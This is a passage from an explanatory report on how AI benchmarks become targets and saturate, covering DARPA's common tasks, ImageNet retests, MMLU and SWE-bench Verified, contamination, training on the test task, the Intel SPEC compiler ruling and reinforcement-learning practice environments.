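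Heat ended the competition to raise clock speeds. The power a circuit uses for switching rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For years engineers had kept the heat under control by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors. But very small transistors leak current even when they are off, which made further voltage reductions difficult. In 2004 Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz and dropped its plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. It moved to processors with two or more cores that share the work. The Core 2 chips it released in 2006 had lower clock speeds than the fastest Pentium 4 but outperformed it.

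## AI benchmarks as shared goals, and why they saturate

Chip makers took 27 years to get from Moore's article to a formal industry plan. AI benchmarks became targets much sooner, because the officials who funded research introduced them to find out what their money was producing.

### DARPA's common tasks

By the mid-1980s, American funders had largely lost faith in AI. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that researchers would claim to have solved the problems in one proposal and promise something more ambitious in the next, until the boom ended. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, got speech and language research funded again by promising sponsors a way to check the results.

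The linguist Mark Liberman describes the format in a set of slides, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018). At the start of each project, the organizers published a detailed definition of the task, the scoring software and training data. They held back the test data for periodic public evaluations run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government body. When the results came out, teams had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

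Many people disliked the idea. Skeptics said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But the scoring was automatic and anyone could run it. According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, presumably on the practice data, since NIST kept the real test. Many groups even joined without funding.

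This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that developers act differently because somebody published a measure. The researchers had said they didn't want to work this way, but they changed their habits after DARPA published a test and tied funding to it. Church and Hestness take the hourly testing story from Liberman, so it has only one source, and his organization distributes benchmark data. But Church worked in the field at the time and agrees that evaluation brought funding back.

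The tests also steered research toward statistical methods and away from hand-written rules. Liberman argues that interpreting ambiguous speech is a kind of gambling, and that automatic scoring rewarded programs that played the odds well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less favorable account, in which DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987 helped drive funding away by showing that sophisticated AI could not beat simple statistics. Both accounts agree that statistical methods won, but they disagree about the effect on funding.

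A benchmark can be a target without its trend line being one. In Liberman's experience, error rates on common tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Church and Hestness say that plots of this progress helped sell the programs to sponsors, so the curves may have affected the pace of research through funding. The teams were trying to beat the best previous result, and neither account mentions a team that worked harder because it had fallen behind the trend.

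Benchmarks later spread to most of machine learning, and researchers concentrated on fewer of them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues analyzed 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. After controlling for the size and age of each research community, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language research. The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. Convenience could explain some of this, since a shared dataset makes results easier to compare. But researchers also needed good results on established benchmarks to get published, which gave them a reason to choose methods that scored well on those benchmarks.

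Decades of using benchmarks as targets have not always ruined them, contrary to Strathern's strong version of Goodhart's law. Church and Hestness give the example of BLEU, which scores a machine translation automatically by comparing it with human translations. Automatically tuning systems to raise their BLEU scores "worked remarkably well," although one would have expected it to find bad translations that happened to score well.

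### Testing old models on new pictures

The most careful test of whether repeated use makes a benchmark less reliable comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. In its best-known benchmark, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years, so the scores might have come to reflect performance on those images more than the ability to recognize objects.

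In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test by repeating the steps that had produced the old one. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph belonged to its category. The researchers mixed original test images into the same tasks so that they could choose new photographs that workers picked about as often as the old ones. The new test had 10,000 images. They also made a new 2,000-image test for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

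Every model did worse on the new images:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Recht and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in almost the same order on both tests. The top model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

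A drop like this can have three causes:

drop = overfitting to the old test + extra difficulty of the new test + chance

Chance contributes little, since with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. To separate the other two, the researchers compared models of different strengths. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most. In fact they generally lost the least. A straight line fits the ImageNet scores well:

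new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7.

The new test was therefore probably harder, despite the care taken to match it to the original. Recht and colleagues supported this explanation with two more ImageNet tests, drawn from the same pool of photographs but using images that workers had picked more often. Models scored about 12 points lower on the main new test than on the original, but about 2 points higher on the test with the most frequently picked images. Although all the images in these tests were correctly labeled, the choice among them moved the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the strongest and weakest of nearly all the neural networks developed after AlexNet.

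Overfitting could have gone undetected if reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The line would look no different, though the rise from one year to the next would still be about right.

Researchers' habits may have limited the damage from repeated testing. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, which Hardt co-wrote, suggests that people mostly publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. If developers see only an occasional clear record, they can learn little about the test's particular images. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm for running competitions, and proved that it measures the best model's error accurately even after many attempts. Alternatively, the models may have been too similar for repeated testing to favor merely lucky ones. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to decide between these explanations.

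### Rankings and scores

Their new test still closely resembled the old one. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to be as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. They chose 1,000 other categories, collected images from across the web, and used software to label them from their captions. They then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new data with the same tuning budget.

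Accuracy on ImageNot was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, partly because its automatic labels were often wrong. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the relative gains were similar, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on each. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that if researchers had spent the decade competing on ImageNot instead, they might have made the same improvements.

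The experiment offers only partial reassurance that ImageNet didn't steer the direction of research, because all nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet. A design that would have done well on ImageNot but scored badly on ImageNet might never have become famous enough to include. The experiment also can't show what vision researchers would have worked on if nobody had asked them to sort photographs into categories.

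Hardt concludes from both experiments that model rankings carry over to new data but absolute scores don't. *Datasets* even denies that a statement like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" is scientifically meaningful, because the number depends so heavily on which images someone happened to collect.

Most trend lines plot absolute scores. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had asked when a program would first recognize 80% of photographs correctly. Programs had already done so on the original ImageNet test. On the new test, the fitted line implies that a model would reach 80% only if it scored about 90% on the original, and the best model had scored 83%. The two tests would therefore give dates years apart for the same ability.

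Rates of progress carry over somewhat better, but not reliably. From VGG to the best CIFAR-10 model, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on the original test and by 10.6 on the new one, so the published curve showed about half the improvement measured on the new test. It is much safer to forecast that next year's best model will beat this year's than to forecast its score.

Rankings are sometimes unreliable too. In the 1990s, support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on benchmarks of handwritten digits. *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled, although they later proved far better on ImageNet. Earlier work that Salaudeen and Hardt discuss found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older image datasets, despite a strong correlation. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training images, whereas developers of language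 models choose their own data. A developer that trains its model on the test task can overtake a rival whose model is otherwise just as good.

### Why scores flatten

A test scored from 0% to 100% stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. This is saturation, and the shape of the scale is enough to cause it. A simple formula describes the usual pattern:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

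Here x is the model's capability minus the difficulty of the test, in suitable units. The floor is the score a model gets by guessing, and the ceiling is the best score a perfect model could honestly get. The score follows an S-shaped curve as x increases.

Take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so that the floor is 25%, and a ceiling of 93%. Suppose that capability grows by exactly one unit every year:

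| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 33% | 43% | 59% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 92% |

Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress sped up, was excellent for two years and then stalled, although the models improved at a constant pace throughout. Training for the test can make a benchmark saturate earlier, but this curve can appear without it, so saturation alone is not evidence that developers trained for the test.

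Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. On ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of images have more than one plausible label. If a photograph shows a dog beside a street sign, a program that reasonably answers "street sign" might be marked wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores under the original labels with their scores under corrected ones. The two rose together among weaker models, but the relationship weakened among stronger ones. Several models agreed with the corrected labels better than the original labels did. Near that limit, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned to repeat the key's mistakes, and rankings become less trustworthy.

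MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, went through the whole cycle in about five years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the scores of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 (best when MMLU came out in 2020) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% |
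| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% |

About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. By 2024 all the leading models scored between 88% and 93%, close enough for the differences to be noise. Over the following two years, companies stopped reporting the score.

These scores rose by 14 points a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but by only 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, a slowdown of more than sevenfold. The slowdown is smaller if we reverse the S-curve formula to recover capability. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, it is about four and a half times. With the ceiling lowered to 93.5% to allow for the faulty questions, it is about two and a half times, though a handful of questions can change this estimate considerably because the scores are so close to the ceiling. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress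 slowed after GPT-4.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks have faulty questions too. SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks a model to fix real bugs from 12 public Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code, and hidden automatic tests check whether its fix works. Many of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers then routinely reported their models' scores on it when they released new ones.

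OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, its engineers examined the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they judged 59.4% of these problems to have serious faults. Some tests required details that were not in the bug report. In one case, a function had to be named "get_annotation," so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs to bugs that the model had not been asked to fix.

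That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. If GPT-5.2 relied on such knowledge to solve all 31, that knowledge added about 6 points to its score.

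This is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's actual questions or answers in the training data. To see how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The contamination could have been accidental, since the bugs and their fixes had been on public websites for years and developers train on large amounts of public code. An evaluator can't tell from an inflated score alone whether the developer meant to inflate it.

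OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI also argued for tests like its own GDPval, where professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This makes contamination less likely but costs much more.

### Choosing tests that current models fail

A new benchmark has to be hard for existing models. According to *Datasets*, researchers ignore a task that seems too easy and may give up on one that seems impossible, so designers aim somewhere in between. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out. Lee reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% by April 2026.

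That is a gain of 31 points in little more than a year, while MMLU scores had almost stopped moving. Steady progress would produce roughly this pattern on two tests of different difficulty. In the example above, a test that starts at 33% gains 10 points in the next year and 16 in each of the two after that, while one that has reached 85% gains 5 and then 2. When scores on a benchmark flatten, attention moves to another one. People who follow whichever benchmark is newest will keep seeing rapid progress, because its designers made it hard enough that current models score just below the steep part of the curve.

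Choosing questions that current models get wrong can also make scores rise even if the models haven't improved. For example, a model might answer each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly half the time, at random. If a designer runs it once and publishes only the 500 or so questions it got wrong, its initial score on the test is 0%. On a second run, the same model would score about 50%. Real models are more consistent, so the effect is smaller, but some of the early gain on such a test may come from how its designer picked the questions.

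The designers would not have published the test if models had done well on it, so low scores at launch, such as 13.4%, can also mislead readers into thinking that models are far from expert knowledge.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark is informative for only a few years, so no single one can show a long trend. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those the index ranks, funded the work, and some of its researchers took part.

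The method assumes that every model has one number for its capability. Every benchmark has a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how quickly scores rise as models pass that difficulty. These numbers predict a score through the same kind of S-curve:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit the published scores, which in 2025 covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

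Models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new one scores 50% on a hard test. A third model, released between them, scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the third model's capability is about 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 2.2 below that of the hard test. The hard test is therefore about 4.4 units harder, and the new model is about 4.4 units more capable than the old one. The trend can continue after a test saturates if enough models have taken both that test and its successor.

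The index deals well with the flattening of scores but does less about other faults in the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimize models for particular tests without making them better in general. Such distortions would cancel out across 40 benchmarks only if they were independent, but most of these tests consist of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, and developers know about nearly all of them.

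Statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If the errors in n benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 40 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. An error that pushes every score in the same direction is worse still, because adding more benchmarks doesn't reduce it at all.

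Preparation could easily be an error of that kind. If developers began training harder for all the well-known tests in the same year, the index would rise faster even if their models' abilities did not. Ho and colleagues propose using the index to detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress, and in simulations they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But faster progress and more preparation would look the same in the index, because both would raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

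## Preparing models for the tasks a benchmark contains

The surest way to distinguish preparation for a benchmark from progress in capability would be to examine a model's training data. Developers rarely publish this data, so researchers have developed indirect methods, mostly using models that anyone can download.

### Three ways to raise a mathematics score

A model can score higher on a mathematics benchmark because it was trained on the benchmark's questions, because it was trained on questions of the same type, or because it has become better at mathematics.

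A benchmark is contaminated when its questions appear in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. From this partial text, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the 500 problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, reproduced the rest for only 3.8%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen's exact reproduction rate fell to zero.

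They also found that rewarding Qwen's answers at random during reinforcement learning, which normally rewards correct answers, raised its score on MATH-500. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and they did little for Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, random rewards gave Qwen no reliable improvement, while correct rewards helped. They concluded that on MATH-500 the training had mostly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

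A model can also complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is easy to guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper from 2025, treats successful completion as a high-precision sign of contamination. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested this on seven models using 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than every model. When the models saw 80% of each problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. When they saw 60% or less, they completed none. So the original finding about Qwen holds up. But models that another developer had built from Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no sign of memorization, so failure to complete the problems is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

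Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to choose training data, without including the benchmark's actual questions. The term comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). In one example from the paper, training a group of older models on a large collection of mathematics problems raised their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, by about 22 points on average.

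A benchmark shows real improvement once every model has had the same practice on its tasks. In that comparison, models pretrained with more computing power still scored higher.

### The Intel compiler

The computer industry has had to decide how much tuning for a test is acceptable. SPEC, a non-profit consortium, publishes standard programs for measuring the speed of processors. A compiler has to translate these programs into machine instructions before a computer can run them, and a good compiler can make the same program run faster on the same processor.

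In February 2024 SPEC ruled against a version of Intel's compiler because it used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to apply an optimization with "narrow applicability." ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the note that SPEC attached to the affected results. SPEC left them in its database as a historical record but said it would publish no more results that used the optimization. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the final number of affected results at more than 2,600.

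The program, which converts documents from one format to another, was one of ten in the suite. SPEC combines the ten results with a geometric mean, so if one test runs k times as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of

k^(1/10)

Making one program run 50% faster would therefore raise the overall score by about 4%, and doubling its speed would raise it by about 7%. This fits the estimate in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* that Intel gained a single-digit percentage. The article compares a server using the old compiler to one with slightly faster processors and a newer compiler that lacked the change. The second server scored higher on nine of the ten tests and clearly lower on the tenth.

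SPEC judged the change by how widely it applied, not by what Intel intended. A reader commenting on the first article pointed out that compiler developers run the same test programs on every new version, so they can tune for them unintentionally. By SPEC's standard, training a model on word problems would be acceptable if it also helped the model with other mathematics. But SPEC could point to a specific change in a specific compiler version, while outsiders usually can't inspect an AI developer's training data.

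### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt fine-tuned all the models on the same task-relevant data, then checked whether the differences in their benchmark scores remained. This let them compare the models without finding out which ones had already been trained for the benchmark's tasks.

They took 56 publicly available models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that date, developers' technical reports had begun to mention training data that resembled benchmark tasks. The researchers tested every model on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark whose scores later flattened. They then fitted a formula to the results:

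accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in pretraining. Below the threshold c, a model does no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at a constant rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Developers appeared to have become much better at using computing power to build capable models.

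The researchers then fine-tuned every model, continuing its training on a smaller, selected set of data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and many went from scores no better than guessing to respectable ones. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

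Perhaps fine-tuning simply erases differences between models, whatever their cause. To check, the researchers ran a controlled experiment with the older models alone. They kept one copy of each model as it was and gave another copy one round of practice, which created an artificial group of "newer" models whose only advantage was preparation. Then they trained both groups further on the same data:

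| Difference in average accuracy, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practiced copies minus unpracticed copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone produced a gap slightly larger than the real one, and equal practice removed it. The experiment shows that preparation is enough to explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out that equal practice would also have hidden some other advantage of the newer models.

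Contamination could have produced a similar gap, so the researchers varied the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Tested this way, newer models were ahead by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. A model that had memorized the questions should have had an advantage in either format, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice tests.

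These scores greatly overstated progress. The researchers drew a curve through the best accuracy at each level of computing power and measured how far the newer models had raised it. After all the models were given equal practice, that improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Equal practice also changed the models' GSM8K rankings, by an average of 7.7 places and by as many as 21.

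Training on practice examples also changed how scores rose with computing power. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training used a certain amount of computing power, and then they improved quickly. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, the improvement began at roughly a twentieth of that amount, and the scores fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computing power much better. Some sudden jumps on capability charts may therefore mark the point at which models learned to handle the test's format.

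### How far the result goes

The MMLU result is easier to interpret than the GSM8K result. Practicing multiple-choice questions from other tests probably teaches a model little about genetics or international law, so most of those 7 points seem to come from preparation. But 600,000 mathematics problems could teach it a good deal of mathematics. If the newer models had learned that mathematics during pretraining, they really were better at word problems, and someone who downloaded one would notice the difference. Some of the 19 points on GSM8K would then count as capability.

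The study also can't show why developers trained their models as they did. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining data, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like questions and answers. Both changes make a model more useful as an assistant, so the developers might have made them even if MMLU had never existed.

Other choices depended more directly on published tests. The teams behind Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 each chose a pretraining data mix partly by comparing how alternatives performed on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 research paper, makes this approach explicit. Its method ranks documents by similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps the top 10% of the text. In these cases benchmarks clearly affect what a model learns, which supports the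 fourth premise for benchmarks but not for trend lines.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task misconduct. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The study also leaves out today's largest models. The models it tested have at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, before reinforcement learning on long tasks became central to training. The researchers found much the same pattern in 36 chat models, which suggests that it isn't limited to models that haven't been trained for chat. But they had to retrain every model they compared, and outsiders can't freely do that with the leading commercial models. If a developer has training data for a task that nobody else can obtain, it may be impossible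 to give every model the same preparation.

### Benchmarks that disagree

If models have prepared unevenly for different tests, the tests should disagree about which model is best. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

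They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before and about 88% afterward, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55, little better than the average, to 0.84.

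A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the practice and 86% after it. This suggests that much of a model's apparent strength in one subject was familiarity with one test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, a paper from March 2026, reports a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. The method is useful because many newer benchmarks don't supply training data.

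The follow-up covers a narrower range of model sizes than the original study, with none above 14 billion parameters. It also measures what a model could do after extra training on the benchmark's kind of task, whereas most people use models as released. But the method is useful for trend lines, because if models from every year get the same extra training, differences in preparation can't explain much of the rise from one year to the next.

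Ranking models by their average score across many tests is a weaker safeguard against training for a benchmark than counting how many rivals each model beats in each test. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, considered a developer who trains a model on some of MMLU's 57 subjects so that it comes top in each of them. For the median model of the 22 they compared, training on 16 subjects was enough to lead the ranking by average score. Counting rivals beaten in each subject raised the number to between 44 and 45, because a large win in one subject then counts no more than a narrow one.

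### Practice environments

Developers now do much of this training through reinforcement learning, and they have to choose what the model will practice. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. The suppliers sell environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of code. Each comes with tasks and a grader, often a program, that scores the model's attempts.

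One typical environment contains a software project with a bug, and the model succeeds if the project's tests pass afterward. This is almost exactly the format of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, and it resembles some of the tasks in METR's suite.

Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since the method works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Buyers therefore want tasks that current models can only just do, and benchmark designers want much the same. One interviewee thought the best makers of practice tasks were probably people who had created widely used benchmarks.

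Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said benchmarks influence how developers train models in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Developers want good scores on release day, he said, so they ask what training would help and "take inspiration from the evals," meaning the tests. He thought they did this inadvertently, and that it could explain why models do so well on hard tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, sometimes introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

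Sutskever compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resembled the first.

He gave a reason for the choice of which environments to build. But some of his testimony is hearsay, since he prefaced his description of other companies' teams with "from what I hear." He also had a company to promote that was pursuing different methods. And he was talking about scores at a product launch, not trend lines.

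The market for environments partly supports him. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. Surge AI's sales page, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, offers coding tasks that are "compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and other products named after the benchmarks Toolathlon and GDPval. Some customers can train on the data first and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter." Surge doesn't name the metrics, which could be a customer's private ones, but it also advertises gains on public benchmarks.

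Other developers train their models on a wider range of tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a new model, describes 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks. The model trained on about 30,000 of them. The developer built most of the environments itself, many of them for finance, scientific research and machine learning. Several of these subjects have no famous benchmark, so the developer can't have chosen them all just to score well on one.

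### Whether practice carries over

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how much practice of this kind helps with other tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved a model's results on all six benchmarks tried. Its score rose by 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks closest to the training, and by more than 14 points on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours and resemble nothing in the training. The SWE-Marathon gain came from solving only four more tasks, however, and could be luck. The gains on three versions of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, were each statistically significant.

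*SEAL* (2026) reports much weaker transfer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on one public benchmark for using software tools raised average scores on unfamiliar tools by only about one point. A modified method that focused on general mistakes, such as changing something without checking it first, produced gains two to four times as large. The researchers ran each condition once, so the exact ratios may not hold.

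In *LegoEnv* (2026), a model's success rate on separate test tasks rose from 37.6% to around 40% in the first 40 steps of training and then stopped improving, while its reward on the practice tasks kept climbing. A developer who published the practice reward as a measure of ability would report steady progress long after the model had stopped improving on the test tasks.

Together, these results suggest that a model can learn programming by practicing on varied programming tasks, but that further practice in the same environments can end up teaching it mainly the specifics of those environments. If developers have trained models for a benchmark's tasks, a rising score on it could reflect either kind of learning.

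Comparing scores on an old public test and a new one is of limited help because the two are rarely equally hard. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet as faithfully as they could, and the new test was still harder. Most new mathematics and programming tests are made with less care to match the old ones. The completion test for contamination avoids this problem because it checks whether the model has memorized the question, not whether it can solve it, but there is no equally simple test for practice.

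### Whether the progress is hollow

Some of the progress that benchmarks show is real, although some people conclude that it must be hollow because developers prepare their models for the tests. The equal-practice study found that, after every model had practiced, newer models were hardly better than older ones that had used the same computing power. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore came from preparation. The gain from scale was real, because accuracy kept rising with computing power even after practice, and leading developers used far more computing power each year.

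A better check is a test that is hard to prepare for without learning the work it represents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. The same table gave about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so more than one developer's models had improved.

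Preparation could account for part of this rise. Developers of the agents tested in 2025 couldn't prepare for an index that didn't exist yet, while developers of the 2026 models had a year's notice and could have bought similar projects from freelancers to train on. But unless preparation explained nearly all of the increase, the models would still have improved substantially without it. If it explained half, an unprepared model would have succeeded on about 22% of the projects, almost nine times the original figure. If it explained nine-tenths, the success rate would have been about 6%, more than double the original.

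Practice for this index is also less likely to be wasted. The projects vary, and people judge the finished product, so a model can't gain much by learning one layout or the quirks of one grading program. A model that had practiced thousands of similar projects would probably be more useful to new clients.

The index will be harder to interpret from now on. Anthropic reports it alongside other benchmarks when announcing a model, which gives competitors a reason to train for it. Testing a model on projects of similar difficulty commissioned after its release would show how much of its score depends on that training.

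## Leaderboards and marketing

Developers put benchmark scores in their launch announcements because hardly anyone can judge a new model for themselves on the day it comes out. A business choosing a model for its software might try only three or four. Investors and job applicants see even less of what a laboratory has built. Journalists can also put a rank in a headline. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that laboratories with the top scores win downloads, citations and public trust.

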